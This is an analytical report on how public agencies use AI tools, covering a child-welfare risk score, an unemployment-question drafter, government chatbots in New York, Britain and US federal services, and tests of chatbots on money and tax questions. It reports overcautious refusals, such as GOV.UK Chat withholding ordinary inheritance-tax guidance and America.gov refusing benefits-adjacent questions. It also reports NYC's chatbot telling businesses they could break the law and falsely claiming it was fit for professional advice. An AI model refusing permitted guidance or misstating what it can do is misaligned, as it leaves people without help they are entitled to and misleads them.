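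**Families have no way to contest a score.** Because parents cannot change their past, the ACLU argues, the Allegheny tool gives them no way to escape it. HRDAG (2023), a group of human rights statisticians that worked on the audit, quotes the audit's conclusion that such predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families. Families may not even know a score exists. In Colorado, those that the county decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

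Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that the score supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The county also commissioned an ethical review from a philosopher and a social work scholar. According to an older county page, they found the tool appropriate because it was more accurate than the alternatives, and argued that refusing to use the most accurate measure would raise its own ethical problems.

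I find this argument partly convincing, but better accuracy on average doesn't help a mother whose file contains a mistake. She faced this risk before the tool, since workers in both counties could already read the same records. But a score makes the mistake harder to find, because the worker sees an 18 without learning which records produced it. In Allegheny, screeners knew so little about how the tool worked that they made a game of guessing. Letting families see and correct their records would answer much of the objection, and the county could keep the tool.

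### Drafting questions for unemployment claims

When someone leaves a job and claims unemployment benefits in Colorado, an official called an adjudicator decides whether she qualifies. If she and her employer disagree about why she left, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. Leaving out a question can lead to another round of letters or a wrong decision.

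Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, worked with the state and the US Department of Labor on a tool that drafts these questions. One language model suggests topics, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from the list or adds her own instructions, a second model writes the questions, and she edits them. The researchers used small versions of Llama 3 to keep claimants' data inside the state's systems, and trained them further on 46,000 examples derived from experienced adjudicators' work.

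Eight adjudicators tested the tool on past claims in which the worker had quit. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, starting with one or the other at random, and produced 788 drafts. Senior staff then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing which drafts had been written with the tool.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). The reviewers did not significantly prefer the drafts written with it (p = 0.37). Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. The tool sped up some simple claims, but on complicated ones editing took as long as drafting would have.

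Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions that the state had originally sent (54% to 31%), but they also preferred the drafts that the trial's eight adjudicators had written without AI to those original questions (56% to 26%). An agency that made only the first comparison would have concluded that the tool worked. The adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew someone was watching. Giving adjudicators fewer cases might therefore improve the questions as much as the software would.

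Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but were as good as their colleagues' with it. This result is plausible, since caseworkers in Los Angeles also gained most on questions they found hard. But it comes from two people whom the researchers selected based on their survey answers, so it needs a proper test with new staff.

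Adjudicators sent 22% of the model's drafts unedited and discarded 1%, and reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the originals. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that staff neither over-relied nor under-relied on the tool. The evidence against over-reliance is limited because nobody planted errors to test whether the adjudicators would catch them. Some of the unedited drafts may have needed no changes, but others may have left out a question without anyone noticing.

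### When staff review protects clients

Staff are most likely to catch a mistake when they have relevant information that the software lacks. The Colorado teams had heard the new allegation and knew that the model could not use it. The Allegheny screeners had the call and the family's records. The caseworkers in Los Angeles could check the chatbot's suggestion only against their own memory of the rules, and many of them deferred to it. An official who approves automated debt notices without seeing how the software calculated them is in an even weaker position to catch a mistake.

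The order of events may matter too. In Colorado, someone read the whole report aloud before anyone looked up the score, so the team could form a view first. The caseworkers saw the chatbot's suggestion as they read each question. An agency could easily copy the Colorado order by asking caseworkers to enter their own answer before the chatbot shows its suggestion. They could then check the manual whenever the two differ. This would not catch errors that the caseworker and the chatbot share, and it would take time, which is scarce in a busy office.

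No trial has randomly varied these conditions, and the studies differ in many other ways. For instance, teams in Colorado discussed each child, while caseworkers answered alone. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether quotations from the policy manual help caseworkers judge a suggestion.

Review also needs to focus on errors that nobody will find later. If a caseworker wrongly tells a client that she qualifies, the benefits office will usually correct the mistake when she applies. If the caseworker wrongly tells her that she does not, she may never apply, so nobody will check the answer. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for questions about eligibility. A less drastic policy would let caseworkers use the chatbot's help when telling clients that they qualify, but require them to find the eligibility rule themselves before telling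 clients that they do not.

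## What happened with government chatbots in use

When a government chatbot answers the public directly, no caseworker sees the answer before someone acts on it. Journalists and agencies have reported on five such systems in Britain and the United States. They document many bad answers but don't name anyone who lost money or came to harm by following one. Some of the people most at risk would never have used these chatbots.

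### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested the chatbot and found that it told businesses they could break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) gives these examples:

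| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No | Workers |
| Can a landlord refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare cases | Tenants on low incomes |
| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No | Customers without a bank card |

The rule on vouchers was not new. Quartz notes that the city has banned such refusals since 2008, with some exceptions.

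A SNAP claimant who believes a wrong answer is usually the one harmed by it, but with MyCity the harm would fall on someone who never used the chatbot. For example, a landlord might ask whether he has to consider an applicant with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that helps pay the rent, and turn her away after reading that he doesn't. She may never learn why he refused or that the refusal was illegal, and she would have no reason to suspect a chatbot.

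People usually have some reason to check advice that could cost them money. A landlord who would rather avoid vouchers has less reason to check when a chatbot's answer lets him refuse them, although he risks a penalty if it is wrong. Some landlords refuse vouchers anyway, and the chatbot would only have given them an excuse. It could have done more harm by misleading landlords who asked it because they wanted to obey the law.

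The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas" and promised to fix them, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). His chief adviser compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that also made mistakes at first. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to keep it online "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU's article of the same title.

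The city rewrote the notice on the page to describe the chatbot as a beta product and to tell users to double-check its answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and the chatbot replied that it was.

TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* reports that a spokesperson for the city's technology office defended the pilot by saying that the site warned users and gave them links to check its answers. A warning can't protect a tenant who never sees the page, and it may not help small businesses much either. In TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*, the director of a hospitality trade group complains about having to go back to his lawyers after asking the chatbot a question, but many shop owners don't have a lawyer to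 consult.

The faults were also hard to reproduce. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and got a flat no. The Markup asked the same question twice in the same words, and both answers were very different from his. The city may have been changing the chatbot at the time, but tenants could still have got a wrong answer depending on when they asked.

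The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot accepted. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close the chatbot to save money. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

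The chatbot stayed online for almost two years after reporters exposed its errors, and the city gave cost as the reason for closing it. The Markup does not identify any tenant or worker harmed by these errors. Finding one would have required asking landlords and employers who broke the rules the chatbot got wrong where they had got their advice.

### GOV.UK Chat's pilots

Britain's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat for 18 months before opening it to a wider public. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people with iPhones asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app.

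Over this period the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, which the team credits to its data scientists and to better language models. Subject experts and automated tools mark the answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the rejected answers deal with only part of the question.

This rule is stricter than either benchmark's. Suppose a good answer needs seven facts, and the chatbot gives six of them correctly and adds nothing else.

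| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Public Benefits Bench: share of points covered | 86% |
| CitizenQuery-UK: balance of precision and recall | 0.92 |
| GOV.UK Chat: accurate or inaccurate | Probably inaccurate |

A chatbot that answered every question this way could score 86% on the first measure and zero on the last. The 90% score may therefore be more impressive than 90% on a benchmark.

However, the questions also differ. People in the pilots asked whatever they liked, and many of their questions were probably simple. Vals AI wrote its scenarios about a programme whose rules vary so much that one state can accept a family that another rejects. The Government Digital Service says its chatbot answers questions about government better than widely used consumer assistants, but does not give those assistants' scores.

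The accuracy figure also has to be read together with the share of questions the chatbot answers, which was 88% of those within its scope. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, then out of 100 people with a suitable question:

- 79 get an accurate answer
- 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one
- 12 get no answer

The nine matter most, but the Government Digital Service does not say how many of them got a false answer and how many got an incomplete one. An incomplete answer can do as much harm as a false one if it leaves out an exception.

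The team found and fixed one cause of missing answers. In the first pilot, the chatbot gave some people no answer because it couldn't confidently answer their questions as phrased. It can now ask them what they mean. This should help people who don't know the official terms, although the team has not published separate results for them.

Some participants said the chatbot had saved them from phoning a department's call centre. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, which is slow for a chatbot but much faster than a phone queue. In a survey of people who had used it in the app, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses listed for that pilot. With so few responses, true satisfaction could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower.

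Other people wanted an adviser who could see their records, which the chatbot can't offer. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to pass users to departmental staff. People sought this kind of help even in the comments under its announcement, where one asked for help with a council tax bill and another wanted a letter about aid for their children.

### GOV.UK Chat in the app

The government released the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app in 2026. The consumer group Which? has asked the app tax questions, but when the chatbot was released, charities mostly raised concerns about who could use it. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* reports that the chatbot needs an iPhone with iOS 16 or an Android phone with Android 10, and works only in English.

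Some older iPhones meet the phone requirement, since iOS 16 runs on models Apple first sold in 2017. But Josephine McCartney, who runs The Childhood Trust, points out that some people have no phone or internet access. She also worries about people who speak English as a second language, who often need extra help to claim benefits.

Lizzie Cho runs Nova New Opportunities, a charity in west London that works with people who have lost trust in government. She expects the chatbot to help people who read well and know how to navigate public services, but to leave out some of those who need help most urgently. People she works with increasingly fear that officials will misuse their data or that what they type will affect their benefits. The government replies that nobody has to share personal information and that the system detects and blocks details such as phone numbers. This answers the privacy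 objection, but people who don't believe it still won't use the chatbot.

The case for the chatbot is also strong. The consultancy Policy in Practice estimates that people in Britain miss out on about £24 billion of benefits and other support each year, partly because of stigma, complexity and not knowing they might qualify. McCartney herself thinks asking a chatbot could remove some of the stigma.

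Amnesty International UK's Javier Ruiz Diaz would be concerned if the chatbot answered questions about entitlements or put people off claiming. Stopping it from answering those questions would prevent some serious errors, but would also make it much less useful to people who don't know what they can claim. As with caseworkers' chatbots, a narrower rule could let the chatbot answer but leave it to an adviser to tell people they don't qualify.

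People who can't use the app are no worse off as long as the website and the helpline remain. The helpline is still open for complex cases. If the government later cut the helpline because most people were using the chatbot, those who can't use it would be worse off.

### The Social Security phone line

A chatbot has made it harder for callers to reach staff at the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits to some 74 million people. In 2025 John McGing called the agency on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments, which it might later claim back.

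When McGing called the Social Security Administration, where he used to work, an AI phone system answered. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, it gave him stock answers to general questions whatever he said, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached a person only when the system seemed to malfunction. He knew from his time at the agency that staff could answer his question, but a caller who didn't know that might have hung up.

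KFF Health News does not report that his son was overpaid, so the harm it documents is wasted time. But preventing people from reaching a person is also a harm, because it removes a protection against every other mistake. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about a cash gift can check it by phoning the office, but only if a person answers. People whose cases don't fit a stock answer have the most to lose. Senator Elizabeth Warren told KFF Health News that the system made it nearly impossible for anyone who needed a translator or a sign language interpreter to get help by phone.

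The agency did not reply to KFF Health News' questions. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, defended the approach in a letter to Warren. He wrote that the agency was becoming "digital-first" and that automation or a callback could now handle the vast majority of calls. He argued that this also relieved pressure on local offices.

He has a point. The agency's old website showed that most callers waited two hours for an answer. If software can handle requests for replacement cards, staff have more time for questions like McGing's. But this works only if the difficult questions reach the staff, and about 6,200 employees had left.

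In July 2025 the agency said that the bot handled nearly 41% of calls. That figure doesn't show how many callers got what they needed. The agency could report the same figure if, out of every 41 callers the bot handled, it solved the problems of 35 and 6 gave up, or if it solved the problems of 15 and 26 gave up. To tell the difference, the agency would have to count hang-ups, requests for a person and repeat calls about the same problem.

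Outsiders had trouble checking because the agency had removed waiting times from its website. Bisignano called those figures "discouraging" and suggested they might put people off calling. According to Warren, he has since promised to publish a list of performance information. The agency has also updated its statistics page.

Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said her team had worked on a similar bot but wanted to clean up the policy data first, so that the bot would give consistent and accurate answers. McGing's call is the kind of failure she says her team wanted to avoid, though former officials may be inclined to criticise their successors.

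KFF Health News also describes a woman who suffered a financial loss that the phone bot did not cause. Social Security stopped paying her after her bank changed its routing number, and she had to borrow from her family. The agency had flagged her account for fraud, and she travelled half an hour to an office to prove who she was. Someone in her position needs to reach a person quickly, and a bot that can't recognise the problem would leave them without money for longer.

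### America.gov's changing answers

The White House's National Design Studio built America.gov as a single entrance to federal services, and the General Services Administration runs it. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the site uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites. For now it only gives answers with links to official pages. From 2027 it should also let people apply for services such as Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

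Reporters first noticed that the Trump administration's new chatbot contradicted the president, and then that its answers kept changing. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that on launch day, 29 September 2026, the chatbot said in the morning that grocery prices had not fallen sharply, refused to answer the same question in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by evening.

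The next morning, a reporter at the news site Axios asked the chatbot who had won the 2020 election. It refused to answer her but answered a colleague in Arkansas. By the time she published her article that day, it was answering her too. The Straits Times reports that on the same day the chatbot refused a question about election fraud but answered one about inflation.

*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) gives several possible explanations for the mixed answers. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, said that a question close to the model's limit for political topics might fall on either side by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently, or the site might be reusing an earlier answer, which it can do for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be the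 cause but said the hidden rules might also be shaping answers to suit the president. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about those rules. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

Many questions about benefits are close to politics, and refusing to answer them could do more financial harm than refusing to say who won an election, which will lose few people money. Someone might ask whether a new law has ended her mother's SNAP benefits because her mother is an immigrant. If a filter for political questions caught this one, the chatbot could answer it at one time and refuse it a few hours later, and she would have no way of knowing that it was worth trying again. Nobody has shown that this happens. There seems to be no published test of America.gov on benefits questions, which is a serious gap because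 the site invites people to start there.

For CBS News, the physician Céline Gounder asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. It got some right and some wrong. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) also notes that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

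Some of its health answers have been good. Legum found that the chatbot corrected Trump's claim that the United States required 72 injections for children. It explained that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues guidance for clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

### When the official source is wrong

A chatbot that answers only from government pages depends on those pages being right. In November 2025 the CDC rewrote a page that had said studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. The page now says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", according to Slashdot's *CDC Changes Webpage To Say Vaccines May Cause Autism, Revising Prior Language*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report. Large studies have found no link. The health department said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based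 science", but career scientists at the CDC had no say in it, according to Axios (2025), citing the Washington Post.

Retrieval-augmented generation offers little protection when the source page is wrong, because a parent who follows the chatbot's link to check its answer finds the same claim. The model in GOV.UK Chat is instructed to ignore what it learned in training. This normally prevents errors, but here it would stop the model from using better evidence from its training.

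Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the problem as well, because they mark answers against the official page. Suppose a chatbot reports its sources faithfully 95% of the time, and 90% of the pages it uses are correct. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of answers that are both faithful and true is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

or about 86%, but the test would show 95%.

Axios reports that the CDC page has kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", now with an asterisk, because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. Two chatbots could therefore cite this page and give opposite answers, if one retrieved the heading and the other retrieved the text below it.

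How much an official source can be trusted depends on the question. A benefits agency sets its own reporting deadline, so its current policy is the right answer even if its public page is out of date, but no agency can decide whether a vaccine causes autism. For medical facts, a government chatbot could draw on independent reviews as well as official pages and tell users where they disagree, though the agency would have to be willing to let its chatbot contradict it. Here too, a bad answer can harm people other than the user, such as children who miss a vaccine.

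### The Cal Fire chatbot

In an emergency, even a correct answer can be too outdated to use. California's fire agency, Cal Fire, introduced a chatbot in 2025 to provide advice on preparing for wildfires and near-real-time information about them. Citibot, which sells chatbots to local governments, built it to answer questions using Cal Fire's two websites.

Reporters at the news organisation CalMatters found that the chatbot correctly listed active fires. But when they asked whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, it gave a six-day-old figure of 50%. By then, the fire was 85% contained. This error was on the safe side, since it made the fire seem less under control than it was. If a fire were growing, information that old could persuade someone to stay at home.

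Small changes in wording also changed the chatbot's answers. The question "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" produced a list of supplies. When the reporters asked about a "go bag" or a "fire preparedness kit" instead, they got a link, sometimes with a message that the chatbot wasn't sure. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, points out that people facing a fire won't stop to think about how to phrase a question.

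The chatbot could not give any information about evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes said it didn't know. Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect it to answer questions about evacuations. He said that if a fire had no evacuation orders, the chatbot should say there didn't appear to be any.

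That answer would be safe only if the chatbot had just checked a live list of orders. If it merely found no orders on Cal Fire's websites, it could tell someone there was no evacuation when the sheriff had ordered one an hour earlier. Until it has access to live data, it should send people to the service that publishes the orders.

Sanchez said that he and a team of about four had tested the chatbot before release by asking it questions they expected from the public. Cal Fire was reviewing users' questions to improve the answers, and he asked people to be patient. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies government AI, argues that agencies should set their standards before they choose a supplier, ideally with an independent body writing the tests. Gascó-Hernandez adds that members of the public should try the system first. This seems a modest thing to ask of an emergency service, because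 otherwise people near a fire might be the first to find a fault. CalMatters does not report that anyone was harmed.

### What press tests and pilots can detect

Reporters can prove that a chatbot has a fault by testing it. At a panel in March 2024, the head of New York's small business department said that the sort of mistake an Air Canada chatbot had made "can't happen to government". Reporters showed with a few questions that a government chatbot had made that sort of mistake.

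Press tests are a poor guide to how often a chatbot goes wrong. Reporters tend to choose questions that they suspect will cause trouble, and the worst answers make the best story. Even a fair sample of 37 questions would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a chatbot got all 37 right, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, would be

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/37) ≈ 0.08

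so it could still be wrong 8% of the time.

Pilots such as GOV.UK Chat's give much better estimates of the overall rate, but they can miss rare and serious errors. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 5,000 questions. It would give about five in the web pilot's 23,838 questions. Government Digital Service scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from that pilot, and a random sample of that size would have only about a 20% chance of including any of them. Agencies can improve the odds by selecting conversations about debt, disability, immigration and illness for review.

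Pilot results also depend on who volunteers. The second pilot included only people with iPhones who were willing to install a test version of an app, and they may have been more comfortable with technology than many benefit claimants. The agency wrote the standard and marked the answers itself, so an outside check of a sample would make the 90% figure more convincing.

Neither method tracks what happens to people after the conversation. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may thank it and leave, and the agency will count her as satisfied. We therefore can't infer much about the number of victims from the fact that none have been named.

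Agencies could start looking for harm from chatbot advice with little extra work. When a benefits office interviews someone about an overpayment, or a city investigates a landlord for refusing a voucher, staff could ask where the person learned the rule. This would find some of the debts and harm to third parties, but it would miss people who never applied. To find them, an agency would have to ask a random sample of chatbot users for permission to call back a few weeks later, and have a caseworker check what each had done.

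## Tests of money and tax guidance

Harm from wrong answers is easier to see in money questions, because the loss is often a sum in pounds. A consumer group, a regulator and a technology company have tested chatbots on such questions in Britain. Most of the tests concern general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people ask instead of an official service.

### Guidance and advice

"Advice" has a narrower meaning in financial regulation than in everyday speech. *Regulated advice* recommends a course of action to a particular person, while *guidance* explains the rules and options and leaves the choice to the person. For example, it is guidance to tell someone that council tax arrears can lead to a visit from bailiffs, but advice to tell them to pay the council £120 on Friday and offer the card company £5.

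The debt adviser Angel Advance points out that only authorised people and firms may give regulated debt advice in Britain. Investment advice is regulated in the EU, and Euronews (2025) reports that no public AI tool was authorised to give it. Clients of authorised firms have some protection if the advice is bad, but the FCA says in The Guardian's *UK consumers warned over AI chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice* (2025) that neither the Financial Ombudsman Service nor the official compensation scheme covers advice from general-purpose AI tools.

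Official tools give guidance rather than advice, partly for these legal reasons and partly because they have so little information about the person asking. According to the consumer group Which?, the government bars the chatbot in the GOV.UK app from acting as a professional adviser on tax, money or law.

A chatbot that can't give personal advice can fail someone in debt. Suppose a woman has £300 to last until payday. She is behind with her rent and council tax, and she owes money on a credit card that charges 30% interest. If she follows the common tip to pay off the most expensive debt first, she would save about £90 in interest over a year but might lose her home. A chatbot can give her better guidance, which is to put rent and council tax before the card, without advising her personally. She would still have to decide how to split the £300 between her landlord and the council, and the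 answer may depend on whether either has already gone to court. If the chatbot says only that it can't advise her, she may pay whoever presses her hardest.

Some evidence suggests that a tool can help by going further. In an earlier randomised trial, the FCA gave people a simple automated tool that advised them on repaying debts, and it significantly improved their decisions. The journalist Julia Bahr, in *FCA*, reports that nearly 3,500 people took part and that many were willing to pay more for the tool than it saved them, perhaps because managing several debts is tiring. The participants resembled the general population and took part online, so people facing eviction might respond differently.

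### The official chatbot on tax

In 2026 Ruby Flanagan, a writer for Which?, asked the GOV.UK app's chatbot about three subjects that the group's readers often raise.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Reducing inheritance tax | No answer after three attempts and a rewording |
| Tax on rental income | Correct but incomplete |
| Making Tax Digital, a new system for reporting income | Detailed and correct |

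The chatbot told Flanagan that it could not give advice on inheritance tax, then that its draft answer broke its content guidelines. It suggested rephrasing the question, but that didn't work. GOV.UK has guidance on which gifts are free of inheritance tax, so the chatbot was withholding guidance as well as advice. Few people on low incomes need to reduce inheritance tax, but if the words "how do I reduce" set off the refusal, a question about reducing debt repayments might do the same. Which? did not test such a question.

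The chatbot's answer on rental income correctly said that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the deadline for registering, but it left out that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting her actual expenses. If a landlord with £6,000 in rent and £3,000 of allowable expenses takes only the allowance, she pays tax on £5,000 instead of £3,000, which costs her an extra £400 at the 20% rate. If she deducts both, she underpays by £200 and may face a penalty, since she remains responsible for her own tax.

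The chatbot also failed to warn that Making Tax Digital now applies to landlords and self-employed people with income above £50,000. It explained the scheme well when Flanagan asked about it by name, but a landlord would have to know about the scheme already to ask that.

One criticism from Which? seems unfair. The chatbot said that someone earning £12,570 a year doesn't start paying income tax, and Which? thought this could mislead people because tax starts just above that figure. The answer was right, although it would have been more helpful to add that any further earnings are taxable.

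### General chatbots on money questions

Which? ran a larger test in September 2025. It put 40 common questions about money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, using a clean browser each time. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning people to get professional help where they need it. The overall scores out of 100 were:

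| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | 70 |
| Gemini | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 64 |
| Meta AI | 55 |

These scores are a poor guide to who would lose money. One question, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?", contained a deliberate mistake, because the allowance for this tax-free savings or investment account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit. Meta AI, which came last overall, and Perplexity, which came first, both caught it, but Perplexity was one of two tools that showed links to paid tax-refund firms.

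The ISA error attracted the most attention, but it would cost most low earners nothing because they don't have £25,000 to invest. It could matter to someone who had just received a redundancy payment or an inheritance. Even then, the correct ISA limit might help them less than a warning that savings above £16,000 usually rule out Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes.

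Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, and the group's press release describe several other errors that could easily cost a low earner money:

| What the tools got wrong | Tools | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with slow broadband can leave the contract without a penalty | Google AI Overviews, Meta AI | An exit fee, if her provider hasn't signed the voluntary code |
| Airlines owe compensation only when they are at fault | All the tools | Compensation she never claims |
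| Visitors to Europe's Schengen area must have travel insurance | ChatGPT | A premium she didn't have to pay, though the cover may be sensible |
| It is fine to withhold money from a bad builder | Gemini | A claim against her for breach of contract |

If a broadband contract costs £30 a month and has ten months left, leaving it could cost up to £300. Someone with no savings might have to borrow the money.

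In a newer test in 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance. Gemini came first with 68%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity came joint last with 60%. Perplexity had come first in the earlier test, but the questions were different, so its lower ranking does not necessarily mean that it got worse. Google correctly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results when the company tested it with web search on.

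Accuracy counted for a fifth of the marks, so an answer could score 80% with no marks for accuracy. ChatGPT scored 58% for accuracy and 66% for clarity.

The tools did best on simple questions, including how much the state pension is worth and how to pay off debt. This is encouraging, but general tips are the easiest part of debt guidance. When Which? asked about council tax reduction, a discount for people on low incomes, ChatGPT linked to a Reddit discussion. Each English council sets its own rules for working-age residents, so someone could read about another council's scheme and wrongly decide not to apply.

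### Paying for a free refund

In the 2025 test, Which? asked AI tools which tax code the user should have and how to claim a refund from HMRC, the British tax authority. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed links to refund companies beside HMRC's free service. Which? describes these companies as notorious for high fees and spurious charges, and it has seen reports that some submit fraudulent or deliberately incomplete claims.

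Consider a care worker who earns £14,570 in a year. She owes 20% of everything above £12,570, which is £400, but her employer used the wrong tax code and deducted £1,000. HMRC therefore owes her £600. She clicks on a refund firm's link because it looks easier. Suppose the firm charges 40% of the refund plus £25. These charges are assumptions, since Which? gives no rates. If R is the refund, f the percentage fee and c the fixed charge, she keeps

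R − (f × R + c) = 600 − (0.40 × 600 + 25) = £335

The firm's £265 is almost a week's take-home pay for her, which is about £269 after tax and National Insurance. If the firm also inflated the claim to £900 and HMRC later recovered the extra £300 from her, she would lose still more:

| | Claims from HMRC directly | Firm makes an honest claim | Firm inflates the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | £600 | £600 | £900 |
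| Firm's charges | £0 | £265 | £385 |
| HMRC takes back | £0 | £0 | £300 |
| She keeps | £600 | £335 | £215 |

The last column leaves out any interest or penalty. It also assumes that the firm keeps its fee on the false part of the claim.

Whether the chatbot harmed her depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have gone straight to HMRC, it cost her £265. If she would have used a search engine, she might have clicked on an advertisement for a similar firm, because Which? has found that search engines also show advertisements for paid services beside official ones. If she would never have claimed, she is £335 better off, even after paying an unnecessary fee. The GOV.UK chatbot avoids this risk because it links only to official pages.

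### The study behind the 57% figure

In September 2026, news reports said that AI chatbots get most financial questions wrong. The source was *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, which produced 10,890 answers. The questions covered subjects such as debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax.

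The headline figure leaves out one retired model. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, gives the main results for the other 17:

| Group | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 43% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Best model: Claude Opus 5 (paid) | 61% |
| Best free model: ChatGPT-5.6 Luna | 44% |
| Worst free model: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |

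The pass rate was 54% for answers to the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% for answers to hard questions, which involved several tax rules and exact figures. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) adds that some models failed 99% of the hard questions.

Saturn's marking was all or nothing, like GOV.UK Chat's: an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs k points and a model covers each one with probability q, independently of the others, then

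share of answers that pass = qᵏ

With seven points per answer, a model that covered 89% of them would pass only about 44% of the time.

"Wrong" also seems too strong a word for many of these answers, given the types of failure. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. That is still a lot, and omissions can also cost people money.

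Saturn's report warns that people who can't afford an adviser are the most likely to rely on free models, which did worse on average than paid ones. But the choice of free model mattered more than paying. The best and worst free models were 26 points apart, while the averages for free and paid models differed by 14.

Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots can't replace the advisers who buy its software. Its results are still plausible, given how strict the marking was, but an independent group should repeat the test with human advisers and guidance staff answering the same questions. The study didn't measure losses, but in a 2025 US survey cited by PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of* (2026), 19% of adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice.

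### Choosing a savings account

The FCA has tested what people do with guidance from a chatbot. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which participants had to choose the right savings account for an invented person. One group read a page of questions and answers written by people. A second group had the same page and could also use a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot.

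The group with only the chatbot chose the right account less often than the other two groups, and adding the chatbot to the page didn't help. Many participants barely used the chatbot, so they saw less information. Those who used it a lot still did worse than people who had the page, although this comparison wasn't randomized.

The chatbot was very limited. A language model, instructed never to give financial advice, had written its answers in advance, and participants could only click on three set questions. A modern chatbot that asked about each person's needs might do much better. Still, the experiment shows that a plain web page can be a strong alternative to a chatbot, as the NHS website probably was in the Oxford trial.

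According to the annexes to *Money talks* (2025), people offered the chatbot were also more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. Here too, the version that led to worse choices would have scored better in a survey.

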